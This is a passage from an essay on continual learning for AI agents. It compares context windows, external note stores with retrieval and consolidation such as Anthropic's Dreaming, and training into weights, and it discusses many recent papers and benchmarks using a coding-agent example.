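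Attention can also pick up a pattern that appears only across several lines. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described an early example to Patel in the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Given a list of house sizes and prices, a model from around the time of GPT-2 continued the pattern, in effect fitting a linear regression to numbers it had never seen, though it did so badly.

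### What reading has over training

An agent can use experience in its context on the next call, without training data, a training job or a test of a new model version. The context also keeps the original wording, so all seven release steps stay in the right order. Full attention had this advantage over compression into weights in the passkey test by Tandon and colleagues.

The context can also hold the evidence for a lesson along with the lesson. Suppose an agent skips a folder of tests after a network timeout and learns to leave that folder out. If the log is still in the window, the agent may be able to infer from the timeout that leaving the folder out was never safe. A one-line note or a weight update may preserve only the habit of skipping it.

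Finally, the model reads past experience together with the current request. The context contains both Marta's name and her date format, so the agent can write the year first for her but not for the colleague who asks next.

### A controlled comparison with fine-tuning

Models also seem to draw more conclusions from facts they read in context than from facts they trained on. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They used made-up facts that the model could not already know. One set, taken from earlier research, was about fictional celebrities, and the others used nonsense words. They either fine-tuned the model on the facts for 200 to 1,000 steps or put the training set into its context, cutting the largest sets to an eighth of their size. The test questions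 had answers that follow from the facts, and the researchers scored which of several answers the model gave the highest probability.

| Training material | What the test asked for | Fine-tuning | Reading in context | Fine-tuning on augmented data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,600 examples about fictional celebrities | The name, given the description, after seeing only name then description | Near zero | Nearly perfect | About as high as reading |
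| 100 comparisons of nonsense things, each stated ten times | The reverse comparison | Weakest | Noticeably better | Better still |
| 69 syllogisms | The conclusion | Somewhat above chance | Much better | Better still |
| 2,200 short articles about 110 invented categories | Reversals and multi-step deductions | Some success | Moderately better | Often better than reading |

Guessing among the four names in the celebrity test would score 25%, so a score near zero is worse than chance. During training the model had answered descriptions with some celebrities' names, and it tended to choose those names whatever the question. In the category test, reading helped very little when the training text gave only one fact about a category.

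For the last column, Lampinen and colleagues prompted a language model to rephrase and reverse each sentence and to write out what each document implied given all the others, then added the output to the training data. This closed the gap and often reversed it, but only because a model had first read the facts in context and reasoned about them.

The improvement from augmenting training data may be limited to the augmented facts. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen, 2026) used the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash and included a second set of facts that the model learned by plain fine-tuning. On that set, a model that had trained on augmented versions of the first set did no better than one that hadn't. Training the model to reason at length before answering worked better, and the benefit carried over to the second set. On pure reversals, though,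 the reasoning model still did much worse than a model with the facts in its context. It recalled one person after another and checked each against the description, which fails if it never recalls the right one.

If the coding agent were trained on "the staging database is at this address", it might therefore be unable to say what runs at that address during a security review. With that note in its context, it could probably answer.

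Reading facts in context doesn't always work better than fine-tuning. With a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, plain fine-tuning did better on some tests, including syllogisms. Reading also did much worse on the celebrity test when nonsense words replaced the names, which suggests that models reason less well over long stretches of unfamiliar vocabulary. An agent that works with a company's internal code names might have the same problem. An earlier paper, *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023), found that the two methods generalised about equally well in models of 125 million to 30 billion weights. This doesn't contradict the Gemini results, because the paper tested how well a model carries a task over to unfamiliar inputs, whereas the Gemini experiments mostly tested deduction from new facts.

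### The forecast that longer windows will suffice

If models learn this well from context, a larger context might remove most of the need to change weights. Amodei told Patel that he saw in-context learning as something like human learning on the job, but "a little weaker and a little short term". He said a person would need days or weeks to read a million tokens. He thought broad training before release plus in-context learning might be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", though he did not claim to know this and said there might be gaps. He also thought Anthropic had a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two.

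Patel objected that coding is a special case, because the codebase already records much of what a new engineer would have to learn. His video editors spend months learning his taste and his audience's, which nobody has written down. Amodei answered that a model with control of a computer could study past interviews, audience comments and the history of edits, and could question the staff. That covers whatever has been recorded or can be put into words. Patel's objection still applies to the rest, and neither of them could say how much that is.

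Patel also pointed out that windows had grown from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023 but had grown little since. He added that users report worse results when the context gets very long. Amodei called this an engineering problem. Serving a long context means keeping the keys and values for all of it in processor memory. He suggested that quality may drop when a company trains a model on short contexts and then serves it with long ones.

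A stronger version of the forecast relies on notes as well as window size. At the end of each task, the model writes a few notes for every later session to read, plus longer documentation to look up when needed. If each session adds 500 tokens of notes and the program reserves half of a million-token window for current work, the other half can hold notes from 1,000 sessions. Before that space fills up, the developer will have released better models, which can use the existing notes and condense them. The developer's ordinary training improves the models' general ability, so the notes only need to contain knowledge of the particular workplace.

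The case for keeping experience in context depends on how well models write notes. A model has to separate what it learned in the session from what a fresh copy would already know, then guess what that copy will need. Developers could train this skill directly by rewarding notes that help a fresh copy do well on the next task. Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, doubt that context alone is enough, since a frozen model cannot adapt to fundamental changes in its data or in what its users need. Frequent model releases partly answer that objection, but a general release will not include one company's unusual methods.

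Some evidence suggests that window size matters even when an agent keeps notes. *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark of long agent runs, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 42 tasks with windows of 200,000 and one million tokens. Both versions could save files and summarise their progress. The version with the larger window scored 5.8 points higher after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve. Each comparison covered a single long run, so it is weak evidence about performance across thirty separate sessions.

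### Thirty sessions against one window

A rough calculation shows how far a million tokens goes. According to *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026), the coding model Qwen3-Coder-Next averages 8 million tokens and 154 turns per problem on SWE-rebench, a set of software repair tasks. Assume that this total counts the whole context again at every turn, and that the context grows evenly to a final length $L$ over $n$ turns. Then

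$$8{,}000{,}000 = \frac{L\,(n+1)}{2}, \qquad L = \frac{2 \times 8{,}000{,}000}{155} \approx 103{,}000 \text{ tokens}.$$

Thirty sessions of that length total about 3.1 million tokens, three times the larger Opus window. The tenth session would overflow it, and the second would overflow a window of 200,000. If the 8 million tokens were all new text, a single session would fill the larger window eight times. A window of 10 million tokens would hold all thirty sessions at the shorter length, but the agent would then process millions of tokens on every call, which would raise the cost of each one.

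A model's usable context may be smaller than its stated limit. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) defines the "effective context window" as the length beyond which a model's reasoning becomes unacceptably poor, and says it is often well below the hard limit. One possible cause, suggested by the attention formula, is that the relevant token's share of attention shrinks as the context grows. If its key scores 10 before the exponential and every other key scores 0, its share among $n$ other tokens is $e^{10}/(e^{10}+n)$, which is 96% for a thousand tokens and 2% for a million. Real models have many attention computations per layer and can learn sharper scores, so this example illustrates the effect but doesn't predict how much their reasoning degrades.

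A long history seems to do more to agents than make them miss facts. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, cites a 2025 study of web agents that completed 40–50% of tasks when the history was short but under 10% when the same tasks were embedded in a longer one. The information they needed was still in the window, but they failed mostly because they lost track of the goal and got stuck in loops.

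*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tried to separate the effect of context length from that of the number of steps. It tested agents on tasks of 2 to 32 steps with the context left alone, compressed or padded. Each doubling of the steps lowered the log-odds of success, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by 0.44 with the context left alone, 0.40 with padding and 0.69 with compression. At these rates, an agent that completed 90% of two-step tasks would complete about 61% of 32-step tasks with its context left alone and 36% with compression.

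The study attributes the decline to the number of dependent steps rather than the length of the text. If that is right, a longer window would not prevent the decline, which would weaken the forecast. But padding lowered success at every task length, though it didn't steepen the decline, so the length of the text seems to matter too. Results from tasks of 32 steps also can't establish what happens at 154 turns, let alone in a context that holds thirty sessions.

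### What the reply about summaries concedes

Defenders of context can answer that the agent need not carry every token forward, since many agents already compact their context by replacing older text with a summary. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* describes two usual triggers: the window is nearly full, or a fixed number of turns or tokens has passed. Neither trigger depends on what the text contains, so compaction can happen in the middle of a failed release, just before the agent has worked out what went wrong.

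A summary kept only in the context window is lost when the session ends. To be available in session thirty-one, it has to be saved between sessions, such as in a file on disk. In the formula from the first section, that file is $S$, and loading it whole is the simplest kind of $R$. The agent still learns by reading, with its weights frozen, but its experience is now in an external store. Loading the whole file works until the notes no longer fit in the window. After that, someone has to build an $R$ that selects which notes to load.

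Keeping the original experience also avoids having to decide in advance what will matter, as the writer of a summary must. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about augmented training data, which someone has to design for particular future tasks. It proposes saving the original experience and putting it back into the context when a task needs it. In the paper's experiments, this overcame many of the failures of training alone, including failures to reverse a learned relation. However, the experiments used an "oracle" to supply the relevant experience, while an agent with thirty sessions of logs has to search for it.

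## The case for an external store

An agent that saves its experience outside the model has to find the right piece later, and most systems do this with the same loop. Suppose the coding agent fails to reach the old staging address in session twelve and finds the new one. It writes an entry with the new address, the date, the project and the session number. Anthropic's *Memory tool* documentation describes a directory where the model can create, read, update and delete files that persist between sessions. Other stores are databases, vector indexes or graphs of linked facts.

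Next, the program indexes the entry. For search by meaning, a separate embedding model turns entry $i$ into a vector $v_i$, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. When session thirty-one begins, the program turns the new request into a vector $q$ and scores every entry by

$$s_i = \frac{q \cdot v_i}{\|q\|\,\|v_i\|}.$$

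The retriever copies the $k$ highest-scoring entries into the context, and the frozen model acts on them. The agent may then store a new entry based on the outcome. With 2,000 entries of 100 tokens each and $k = 10$, the model reads 1,000 tokens of entries instead of 200,000.

A lesson helps only if every step works:

$$P(\text{helps}) = P(\text{written correctly}) \times P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{used}),$$

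where each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. If each is 90%, the lesson helps 73% of the time.

### Notes that people can read and move

Letta, a company that sells memory systems for agents, argues for an external store in *Continual Learning in Token Space*. It treats an agent as the model's weights plus the text that conditions them, and proposes improving the text while leaving the weights unchanged. A person can open the notes, find the line about skipping the test folder and correct it. An entry can carry a date, so the agent can tell which of two staging addresses is newer. An entry can also apply to only one user or project, as Marta's date format should. If the company using the agent switches to a new model, it can keep the notes, but an adapter trained for the old model is useless.

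Letta also argues that text is a richer signal to learn from. Reinforcement learning often reduces a whole run to one number, which might be zero after a failed release. A note can record what went wrong, for example that step four ran before step three.

Letta overstates how much easier it is to undo mistakes in a notes file than in a model. It contrasts notes, which are easy to restore to an earlier version, with models too large to copy at every update. But an adapter is a small file, and a company could keep hundreds of them. A stronger advantage of notes is that people can read them, which is also why Xu, Dai and Zhang accept external stores.

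Some vendors report that stores improve results as well as oversight. Microsoft's *Memora*, for example, claims better scores on LoCoMo and LongMemEval than a model reading the full history, with up to 98% fewer tokens in the context. Anthropic published a study, *The components of agent memory*, on 6 November 2026. On database questions from the continual-learning benchmark CL-Bench, its Claude Opus 5.5 model scored 0.838 with memory and 0.655 without, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明*, a Chinese news report. This benchmark is different from the CL-Bench that Ren and colleagues used. Both companies were testing their own products.

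### Deciding what to write down

Anthropic's study also looked at how well models choose what to save. Two Claude models played the video game Pokémon Red, in which a player earns badges by beating the leaders of a series of gyms, and each had a folder for notes. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the state of play after about 10,000 steps:

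| Model | Files | Characters of notes | Badges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 (older) | 413 | nearly 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5 (newer) | 10 | about 43,000 | 4 |

Sonnet 3.7 often opened a new file for each battle, item and character. Its notes went out of date as the game moved on, and at one point it spent 17 steps creating and deleting files without making a move. Fable 5 recorded strategies it had tried and rules it had worked out, but not its money or map position, which it could always read off the screen. By the same logic, the coding agent should save the reason the second release failed, but need not save an address that a configuration file already contains.

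The table is weak evidence that fewer notes cause better play. It compares one game per model, as Thomas cautions in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon*, and a newer model would probably play better whatever it wrote down. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) reports a more direct test, an Anthropic experiment that changed only the instructions. More explicit directions about memory raised an older model's score from 0.364 to 0.641. Stronger models often did better with broad goals than with detailed rules.

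### Rewriting the notes between sessions

After hundreds of sessions, even a careful agent's store contains duplicates, outdated facts and guesses. AAIF observes that such a file stays readable while its contents become harder to trust. Consolidation into text addresses this by having a model reread past work and rewrite the entries.

Anthropic launched a feature for this, called Dreaming, in May 2026. According to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*, a Dreaming job reads an existing store and up to 100 past sessions, then builds a new store without duplicate or outdated entries, leaving the original intact. The job runs separately from the agent's tasks, and developers can apply its changes immediately or review them first.

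In its launch talk, Anthropic demonstrated Dreaming on a week of sessions from agents that respond to computer outages. The job merged five duplicate entries and deleted a stale one. It also found that several agents had started work exactly 60 seconds after a spike in processor use, a pattern that no single agent could have seen from its own session. Anthropic also cited a customer, Harvey, which reported a sixfold rise in task completion on one of its legal benchmarks. Since a completion rate cannot exceed 100%, Harvey must have started at 17% or lower, so the figure is weak evidence of how much Dreaming helps agents that already work fairly well.

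The Pokémon experiments include an example of a corrected note. Claude had to cross a cave from west to east. It used a building near the western entrance as a landmark, but its notes placed the building on the eastern side. Each time it left the building, it therefore treated the cave as already crossed. With this note, it fell from the same ledge three times and then walked back to the previous town. Anthropic then ran Dreaming on the same notes. The model compared them with the word-for-word log of the session and corrected the error, and Claude then reached the city beyond the cave in just under 2,000 steps.

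That error was easy to catch because the log contradicted the note. The coding agent's false lesson about the test folder would be harder to catch because the log of the successful release seems to confirm it.

Consolidation can also make a store worse. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes an agent that compressed 2,416 memory entries into 106. The agent had guessed from a bar on the screen that it had a limited number of moves. During consolidation it filed this guess under "CONFIRMED MECHANICS", and it treated the guess as fact from then on. The paper also studies a later version of the agent that keeps much of its memory as scripts, which it can run and check against the game's log. Prose can't be run, so the original logs need to remain available for checking a store of prose.

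Some systems rewrite more than notes. In Karten's *Continual Harness*, a separate model call rereads the agent's raw trajectories and updates its instructions, memories and saved routines during a run. Across 25 games, saved routines produced 62% of the agent's actions. The agent reused its routines heavily, but this figure doesn't measure how much they improved its play.

Consolidation can also create new material, such as a wiki of linked pages. Lorica reports that in Anthropic's study, answers using a wiki met 87% of the grading criteria on merger questions that required facts from several documents, compared with 73% for search alone. According to IT之家, in another test on about 350,000 company documents, the share of criteria met on 25 questions rose from 13% to 48% when Dreaming covered 128 sessions instead of 2. Lorica warns that such wikis take computation to maintain and can outgrow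 the documents they summarise.

### Rules that the agent stored but did not see

Developers of methods such as Agentic Context Engineering, in which a written playbook evolves with use, often justify them by the cost of fine-tuning or the forgetting it causes. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) notes that these developers seldom compare playbooks with fine-tuning directly. Its benchmark does so on ARC, the coloured-grid puzzles that Zweiger and colleagues also used.

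The main test is a stream of 200 puzzles built on 25 rules. Each rule comes up eight times, with gaps in between and a new grid every time, so a saved answer is useless but a saved rule is not. The agent pays one point for each wrong answer and one for each worked example it requests. A failed puzzle costs 16 points. Lenton and colleagues compare each agent with a copy whose memory they wipe before every puzzle, and define the share saved as

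$$S = \frac{U_0 - U}{U_0},$$

where $U$ is the average spending of the agent with memory and $U_0$ that of the wiped copy. After the stream they freeze the agent and measure $S$ on fresh puzzles from the 25 rules, and again on 100 tasks it has never met.

Lenton and colleagues ran the model GLM-5.3 Flash in prime-agent, an open agent framework. GLM wrote down a rule for every task, but on later puzzles the framework showed it only six entries, chosen before the task was known. Those entries included the right rule on 40 of 154 occasions, or 26%. Picking six entries at random from a store of 25 would include it 24% of the time, though the comparison is rough because the real store grew during the stream. With this memory, GLM saved 25% on familiar rules. A much simpler program, which kept the worked examples for each task and replayed them whenever the task returned, saved 44%.

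Other frameworks failed at different points in the loop. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, prime-agent kept an entry for later sessions only if the model marked it as global, and the model never did. The hermes-agent framework loaded its saved skills every time, but they contained only general advice. OpenClaw never moved anything into lasting memory.

The results improved greatly when Lenton and colleagues told the agents to write a program for each task, check it against the examples, store it under the task's name and run it next time. GLM then saved 74%, and GPT-6 Luna saved between 62% and 72% across the three frameworks. So the stores could hold what was needed, but the agents had not used them effectively without these instructions. The benchmark also made retrieval easier than it usually is, because every puzzle came with a label for its task, while few real requests come with a label that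 matches the right note.

The notes also transferred between models less easily than Letta's argument suggests. GLM played the stream and wrote notes, but they gave a weaker model, Qwen3.5-9B, no measurable benefit. Qwen saved 34% only when both models had the detailed instructions.

On unseen tasks, no framework's notes produced a measurable saving, even with those instructions, but training the weights did. Lenton and colleagues repeatedly trained an adapter for Qwen to copy the replies GLM would have given in situations Qwen had reached. Qwen then saved 57% on familiar rules and 29% on unseen tasks. It also solved 47 to 52 of the 100 unseen tasks, up from 18. Part of this gain came from learning to operate the framework, since untrained Qwen solved 31 of the tasks in a simple loop without it. The method also needs a stronger model to imitate, which an agent built on the best available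 model does not have.

This is the best direct support so far for Xu, Dai and Zhang's claim that notes do not generalise, but it covers only small models on the easiest set of ARC puzzles. Some of prime-agent's tools, including one for refining what it had learned, also failed to load in these runs. Lenton and colleagues attribute the lack of transfer to what these agents stored, which was whole programs, rules for single tasks or general advice. ARC puzzles share many basic operations, so a store of reusable parts might do better. *ArcMemo* (2025) tried something similar, storing each idea from a solved puzzle as a separate entry, and its score on ARC's first edition rose from 55.17 to 59.33. The gain is modest, but it came on puzzles the agent had not seen.

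### What search by meaning can miss

Even when a program has the task before it searches, similarity search can return the wrong notes. AAIF points out that search by meaning may return related text that lacks the exact information, and recommends adding keyword search for identifiers, file names, version numbers and error codes. For example, notes about errors 4011 and 4012 may have nearly identical vectors even if their fixes are unrelated.

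Storing each note as a single vector also limits which notes a search can return together. Suppose each vector has only two numbers and length one, so that every note is a point on a circle. A query is a point on the same circle, and its two best matches are the two nearest notes, which are always neighbours. Ten notes form 45 pairs, but only ten of those pairs are neighbours, so no query can return any of the other 35 as its top two.

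Longer vectors relax this limit. In exact arithmetic, $2k$ numbers per vector are enough to let a search return any set of $k$ notes, if someone chooses the vectors for that purpose. An embedding model instead places them by meaning, and computers store them with limited precision. Two notes that matter together only because of how one company works, such as one on the release procedure and one on a supplier's holidays, may therefore never appear in the same search results. Retrieving more notes helps but also brings in more irrelevant text.

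Keyword search largely avoids the geometric limit because it in effect gives every word its own dimension. It fails when the request and the note use different words for the same thing, such as "staging database" and "practice copy".

An agent can also get around this by running its own searches. Claude, for example, can search its memory files with grep, a standard tool for finding text, read one note and then search for another. The two notes no longer have to match the same query, and if one word finds nothing, the agent can try another. This takes extra calls, and the agent has to suspect that a useful note exists. It will probably look for notes before a release, but it is much less likely to do so before writing a date, so it could miss Marta's preference. For cases like hers, Lorica suggests keeping frequently used information readily available, with a small index that points to the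 detailed records.

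## The case for combining them

An external store works best for notes the agent knows to look for. Weights need no lookup but are slow to change. Many researchers therefore propose using all three places for different jobs. The context holds the current task, the store keeps recent episodes and facts that may change, and training gradually adds whatever recurs to the weights. For the coding agent, today's release log would stay in the context and the staging address in the store. After some months, training the weights might give the agent a general grasp of how the company's code fits together.

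### A theory of memory in the brain

This division of labour borrows from complementary learning systems theory, an account of mammalian memory that McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) set out in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*. The paper starts with people who had damage to the hippocampus, a structure in the brain's temporal lobes, and to the regions around it. After surgery there, a patient known as HM kept his intelligence and his old memories, but had severely impaired memory for events after the operation and in the weeks and months before it. Such patients can still learn skills through practice, such as tracing a figure seen in a mirror.

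Animal experiments suggested that memories change location over time. Rats whose hippocampus was damaged within 24 hours of an experience did no better than chance when tested on it, but rats whose hippocampus was damaged later did much better. Fading alone cannot explain why a longer delay helped, so something outside the hippocampus must have been strengthening the memory.

McClelland and colleagues propose that an experience first changes connections in the hippocampus, which learns quickly. The hippocampus can then replay the experience by reproducing the original pattern of activity in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. Each replay changes the neocortical connections a little, and after enough replays the memory no longer needs the hippocampus. If each replay closed 2% of the remaining gap between what the neocortex produces and the original experience, for example, fifty replays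 would close $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%, of the gap.

Their explanation for the slowness comes from artificial neural networks. A network discovers the structure that many items share only if it learns each item gradually, mixed in with the others. Learning one new item quickly would disrupt what the network already knows. The hippocampus lets an animal remember a single event at once, and replay mixes that event with others.

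Experiments show that some memories depend on the hippocampus indefinitely, contrary to the older view that memories eventually transfer completely to the neocortex. *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems* (Sun, Advani and colleagues, 2023) offers a reason. In its simulations, a "teacher" produced examples from a fixed rule plus random noise, a "notebook" stored 100 of them, and a "student" network with 100 inputs learned from the notebook's replays. When there was no noise, more replay always improved the student's predictions on new cases. When the signal was four times as strong as the noise, replay helped up to a point and then did harm, because the student began to learn the noise. When the noise was twenty times stronger than the signal, even a little replay could do harm.

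Sun and colleagues conclude that the brain should consolidate a memory only as far as this improves generalisation. In their model, a learner can decide when to stop by holding back a tenth of the stored examples and checking when its errors on them start to rise. The same test would suit an agent that trains on its own logs.

### What carries over to language models

The argument about interference applies fairly directly to language models, which also learn through small changes to connections that many pieces of knowledge share. It is a reason to mix old data with new during training, and to store new experience outside the weights first. Not everyone accepts the theory as an account of the brain, but the argument about networks doesn't depend on that.

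The analogy is much weaker evidence about whether an agent needs to move experience into its weights. Han and colleagues treat terms such as "episodic memory" as design vocabulary, not as evidence that language models remember as people do. In the simulations by Sun and colleagues, the notebook generalised poorly on its own. But a frozen language model can reason about the notes it reads, and in the Gemini experiments it often drew more conclusions from facts in its context than from facts it had trained on. A file on disk also keeps its contents as long as needed. Unlike a brain, which serves one animal, one set of weights may serve thousands of users whose experience should not mix.

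### Two designs for an agent

Dorovatas and colleagues turn the idea into an architecture in a position paper that grew out of a seminar on continual learning. It has three main parts:

- The **core model** supplies general abilities such as reasoning and tool use, and can work without long-term memory.
- **Working memory** holds what the current task needs, including any retrieved memories, and empties afterwards.
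- **Long-term memory** keeps facts, events and personal details between tasks. It may consist of text, saved activations or a small separate network.

The system has two modes. While it interacts with the outside world, it retrieves memories, acts, and decides what to record. At quiet times it replays long-term memory, trains the core model on the useful parts, and tidies or discards entries. Dorovatas and colleagues want this training to improve general skills, not to make the core model memorise episodes, and they want updates to be rare, which reduces the risk of catastrophic forgetting. They report no experiment with the full system.

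They leave open when training should happen. *Learning What to Remember and What to Internalize in LLM Self-Evolution* (Ji, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives three triggers for it: the agent's results have stopped improving with notes alone, it has collected enough good trajectories, or it fails so often at the start that it has nothing useful to write down.

In *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, Xu, Dai and Zhang draw on the same theory but put more weight on control. Their agent works from its external store while a separate training channel, with its own checks, runs in the background. Tool outputs, changing facts and anything specific to one user or task stay in the store. They keep the store separate from training because a false note planted by an attacker may affect one project if it stays in the store, but could affect everyone if it is trained into shared weights.

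Xu, Dai and Zhang favour narrow, removable adapters, whereas Dorovatas and colleagues aim to improve the core model itself and warn that adapters are hard to merge and can make forgetting worse. Adapter updates are easy to reverse, but updates to the core model benefit every task.

*Dual-Layer Agentic Memory with Fast Write Routing and Slow Consolidation* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026) presents a working version. A small model screens each incoming fact and passes uncertain cases to a larger one, which decides whether to store them. The system later fine-tunes the model on stored facts. It deletes an entry only if the updated model can answer enough test questions about it without retrieval, for example at least four out of five. The screening removed up to 68% of redundant entries and kept over 98% of the accuracy the agent had when it stored everything. But the facts came from a standard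 question-answering dataset, not from an agent's own work.

### Rules for what moves into the weights

All of these designs need a rule for choosing. Researchers have proposed four main criteria.

**Recurrence.** Experience that keeps coming up repays the cost of training. Wu, Ding and Huang (2026), in *Not All Experience Belongs in the Weights*, define the recurrence of an item $d$ as

$$r(d) = \operatorname*{mean}_{p}\; \frac{m_p(d)}{n_p}.$$

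The mean covers every run $p$ that produced the item. Here $n_p$ is the number of runs in the same application but on a different kind of task from $p$, so repetition within a single kind of task doesn't count, and $m_p(d)$ is the number of those runs that contain the item's identifying key. If only one run produced an item, and its key appears in 8 of 20 such runs, then $r = 0.4$.

**Stability over time.** Frequency alone is a poor guide, because frequently used knowledge can go out of date. Ji and colleagues trained a model with eight billion weights to answer questions about tables using software tools, then renamed the tools. Its success rate fell from 40.5% to 16.5%, and its share of correct tool calls from 96.5% to 54.0%. When they labelled changeable knowledge and added rewards that discouraged memorising it, the model succeeded on 32.4% of tasks with renamed tools. They would keep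 tool names and table layouts in notes, train durable reasoning patterns into weights, and hold back general strategies, such as debugging plans, until repeated evidence shows that they last.

**Dependence on the situation.** Some experience is useful only in circumstances like those that produced it. Wu and colleagues measure this by comparing repeated occurrences of an item:

$$\kappa_0(d) = 1 - \frac{a_R(d)}{a_E(d)},$$

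where $a_E$ is how often the content agrees between nearly identical situations, and $a_R$ is how often it agrees between loosely similar ones. If the figures are 95% and 38%, then $\kappa_0 = 0.6$, and the item should probably stay in a note that the agent retrieves when the situation matches. In tests with phone-operating agents, a rule combining this measure with recurrence correctly predicted the better place for each kind of experience on model families left out of the fitting.

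**Sensitivity.** Private experience should not be stored in weights that other people use. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review, recommends keeping personal memory separate even from an agent's general store, on the grounds that it is subject to different rules on retention, retrieval and privacy. Sensitivity matters less as a criterion when each user has a separate adapter.

Applied to the coding agent's four items, the criteria give these results:

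| Item | Recurrence | Stability | Dependence on the situation | Sensitivity | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Staging address | High | Low: it has already moved | Low | Internal to the company | Store |
| (b) Seven release steps | High in releases, low elsewhere | Fairly high | High: the next step depends on the last | Internal to the company | Store, perhaps weights later |
| (c) Marta's date format | Only in her requests | High | High: it depends on who is asking | Personal | Store, under her name |
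| (d) Tests that may be skipped | High | Apparently high | Apparently low | Low | Weights |

If the choice depended only on how often information recurs, the staging address would be stored in the weights, where it would be wrong after the staging server next moved. The release procedure is the hardest to place because a company might use the same steps for years, but only during releases.

The false lesson does best on all four criteria. The agent skips the folder at every release, so the lesson recurs, and it looks stable because nothing contradicts it. It also seems independent of circumstances, because the logs show the agent doing the same thing in every situation. The criteria measure how widely and how long a lesson applies, assuming it is true. Someone still has to run the skipped tests before any model is trained on those logs.

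### When the two copies disagree

Keeping the same experience in both weights and notes creates a problem when only one is updated. Wu and colleagues trained agents on one version of a set of apps, then tested them on a newer version. Compared with an untrained agent, the outdated weights alone lowered success by 8.4 points, and notes about the new version alone raised it by 3.3 points. Agents with both did 2.7 to 12.7 points worse than agents with only the notes.

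The disagreement was worst for items that recurred often, which had seemed best suited to weights. At the first step where the two versions required different actions, agents followed the note in 43% of cases for these items and 52% for rare ones. They took neither action in 36% of cases for the frequent items and 14% for the rare ones. If the old staging address were in the weights, an agent with a correct note might therefore still use the old address, or use neither.

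Supporters of combined systems can reply that good routing keeps changeable facts out of the weights in the first place. That helps with the address but not with a release procedure that stays fixed for two years and then changes. *Route to Remember* offers a further safeguard, which checks each answer against the store:

1. A model with an adapter for that user answers from its weights.
2. The program searches the store twice, once with the question and once with the answer.
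3. A verifier labels the answer as supported, conflicting or unsupported.
4. Unless the store supports the answer, the base model answers again from the retrieved notes without the adapter.

This scored 6.2 points higher than the weights alone on questions about long conversation histories. Accuracy improved on five of six question types but fell from 76.0% to 66.1% on the sixth, which the benchmark calls memory conflict. The check also depends on an up-to-date store. A third of all verdicts were conflicts before the researchers merged old entries with the ones that replaced them, and about 1% were afterwards. Every answer now needs a search, so the agent also loses part of the savings expected from using weights.

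Li and colleagues avoid duplicates by deleting each note once the model has learned its content. But the note was the copy people could read and correct, so deleting it makes later errors harder to find.

### Deletion and testing

Removing a lesson from a combined system means removing it from both the notes and the weights. If the company deletes only the note about the test folder, the agent may go on skipping the tests and may even write the note again. Xu, Dai and Zhang answer that provenance records show which updates used a bad trajectory, so operators can switch off the affected adapter. This works only if the adapter's scope is narrow, because switching it off also removes every good lesson it contains. They concede that unlearning remains an open problem, and removing a lesson from weights is much harder than deleting a line of text.

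Combined systems are also harder to test, since training changes how an agent uses its notes. Wu and colleagues replayed individual steps with and without a retrieved note. Before training, a note changed the agent's action in 42% of the steps. After they trained the same lessons into the weights, notes that recorded earlier mistakes and their corrections changed it in only 15%. A test of the notes with last month's model may therefore be a poor guide to how they work with this month's. Notes can also affect training. Ji and colleagues point out that an agent trained on trajectories produced with notes may absorb the notes' contents without anyone choosing to put them in the weights.

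One reply is to test each new version of the model both with and without its notes, as Xu, Dai and Zhang recommend, and to update the weights rarely enough to test each version fully. That makes changes to the model manageable, but the notes may still change every day. Xu, Dai and Zhang list reproducibility and certification among the unsolved problems, and they don't claim to have shown that experience can be consolidated reliably into weights at large scale.

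## Whether procedural skill is better kept in weights or in text

The release procedure was the hardest of the coding agent's four items to place because it is a skill as well as a list. An agent with this skill knows the seven steps, chooses the right one for the current state, such as returning to step three when step four has failed, and executes each step without hunting for a command or mistyping an option. An agent can have some of these abilities without the others. For example, it might be able to recite all seven steps and still run step five after step four has failed.

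The usual argument for weights is that practised skill becomes automatic. A trained typist would type very slowly if she had to look up where the letters are. In *Memento No More*, Alakuijala, Gao and colleagues (2025) compare an agent that relies on an ever-longer prompt to a person with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new memories and gets by on handwritten notes. An example in favour of text is airline pilots, who still work through written checklists after thousands of hours of flying. The checklists stay the same on every flight until the airline corrects them. According to *A Survey on the Memory Mechanism of Large Language Model based Agents* (2024), text is easier to interpret, extend and edit, while weights hold more information in less space.

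The typist and the pilot may both be right, if different parts of a skill belong in different places.

### The same experience sent to both places

Most comparisons of weights and text use complete systems that differ in what they store as well as where they store it. Wu and colleagues avoided this by cutting trajectories into small items and storing the same items in both weights and text. Their agents operate phone apps by looking at the screen and tapping. Each agent attempted 122 kinds of task 20 times on MobileGym, a simulated phone with 20 apps, and a rule-based program extracted four kinds of item from the logs.

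| Kind of item | Example | Recurrence | State-conditionality | Weights minus context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
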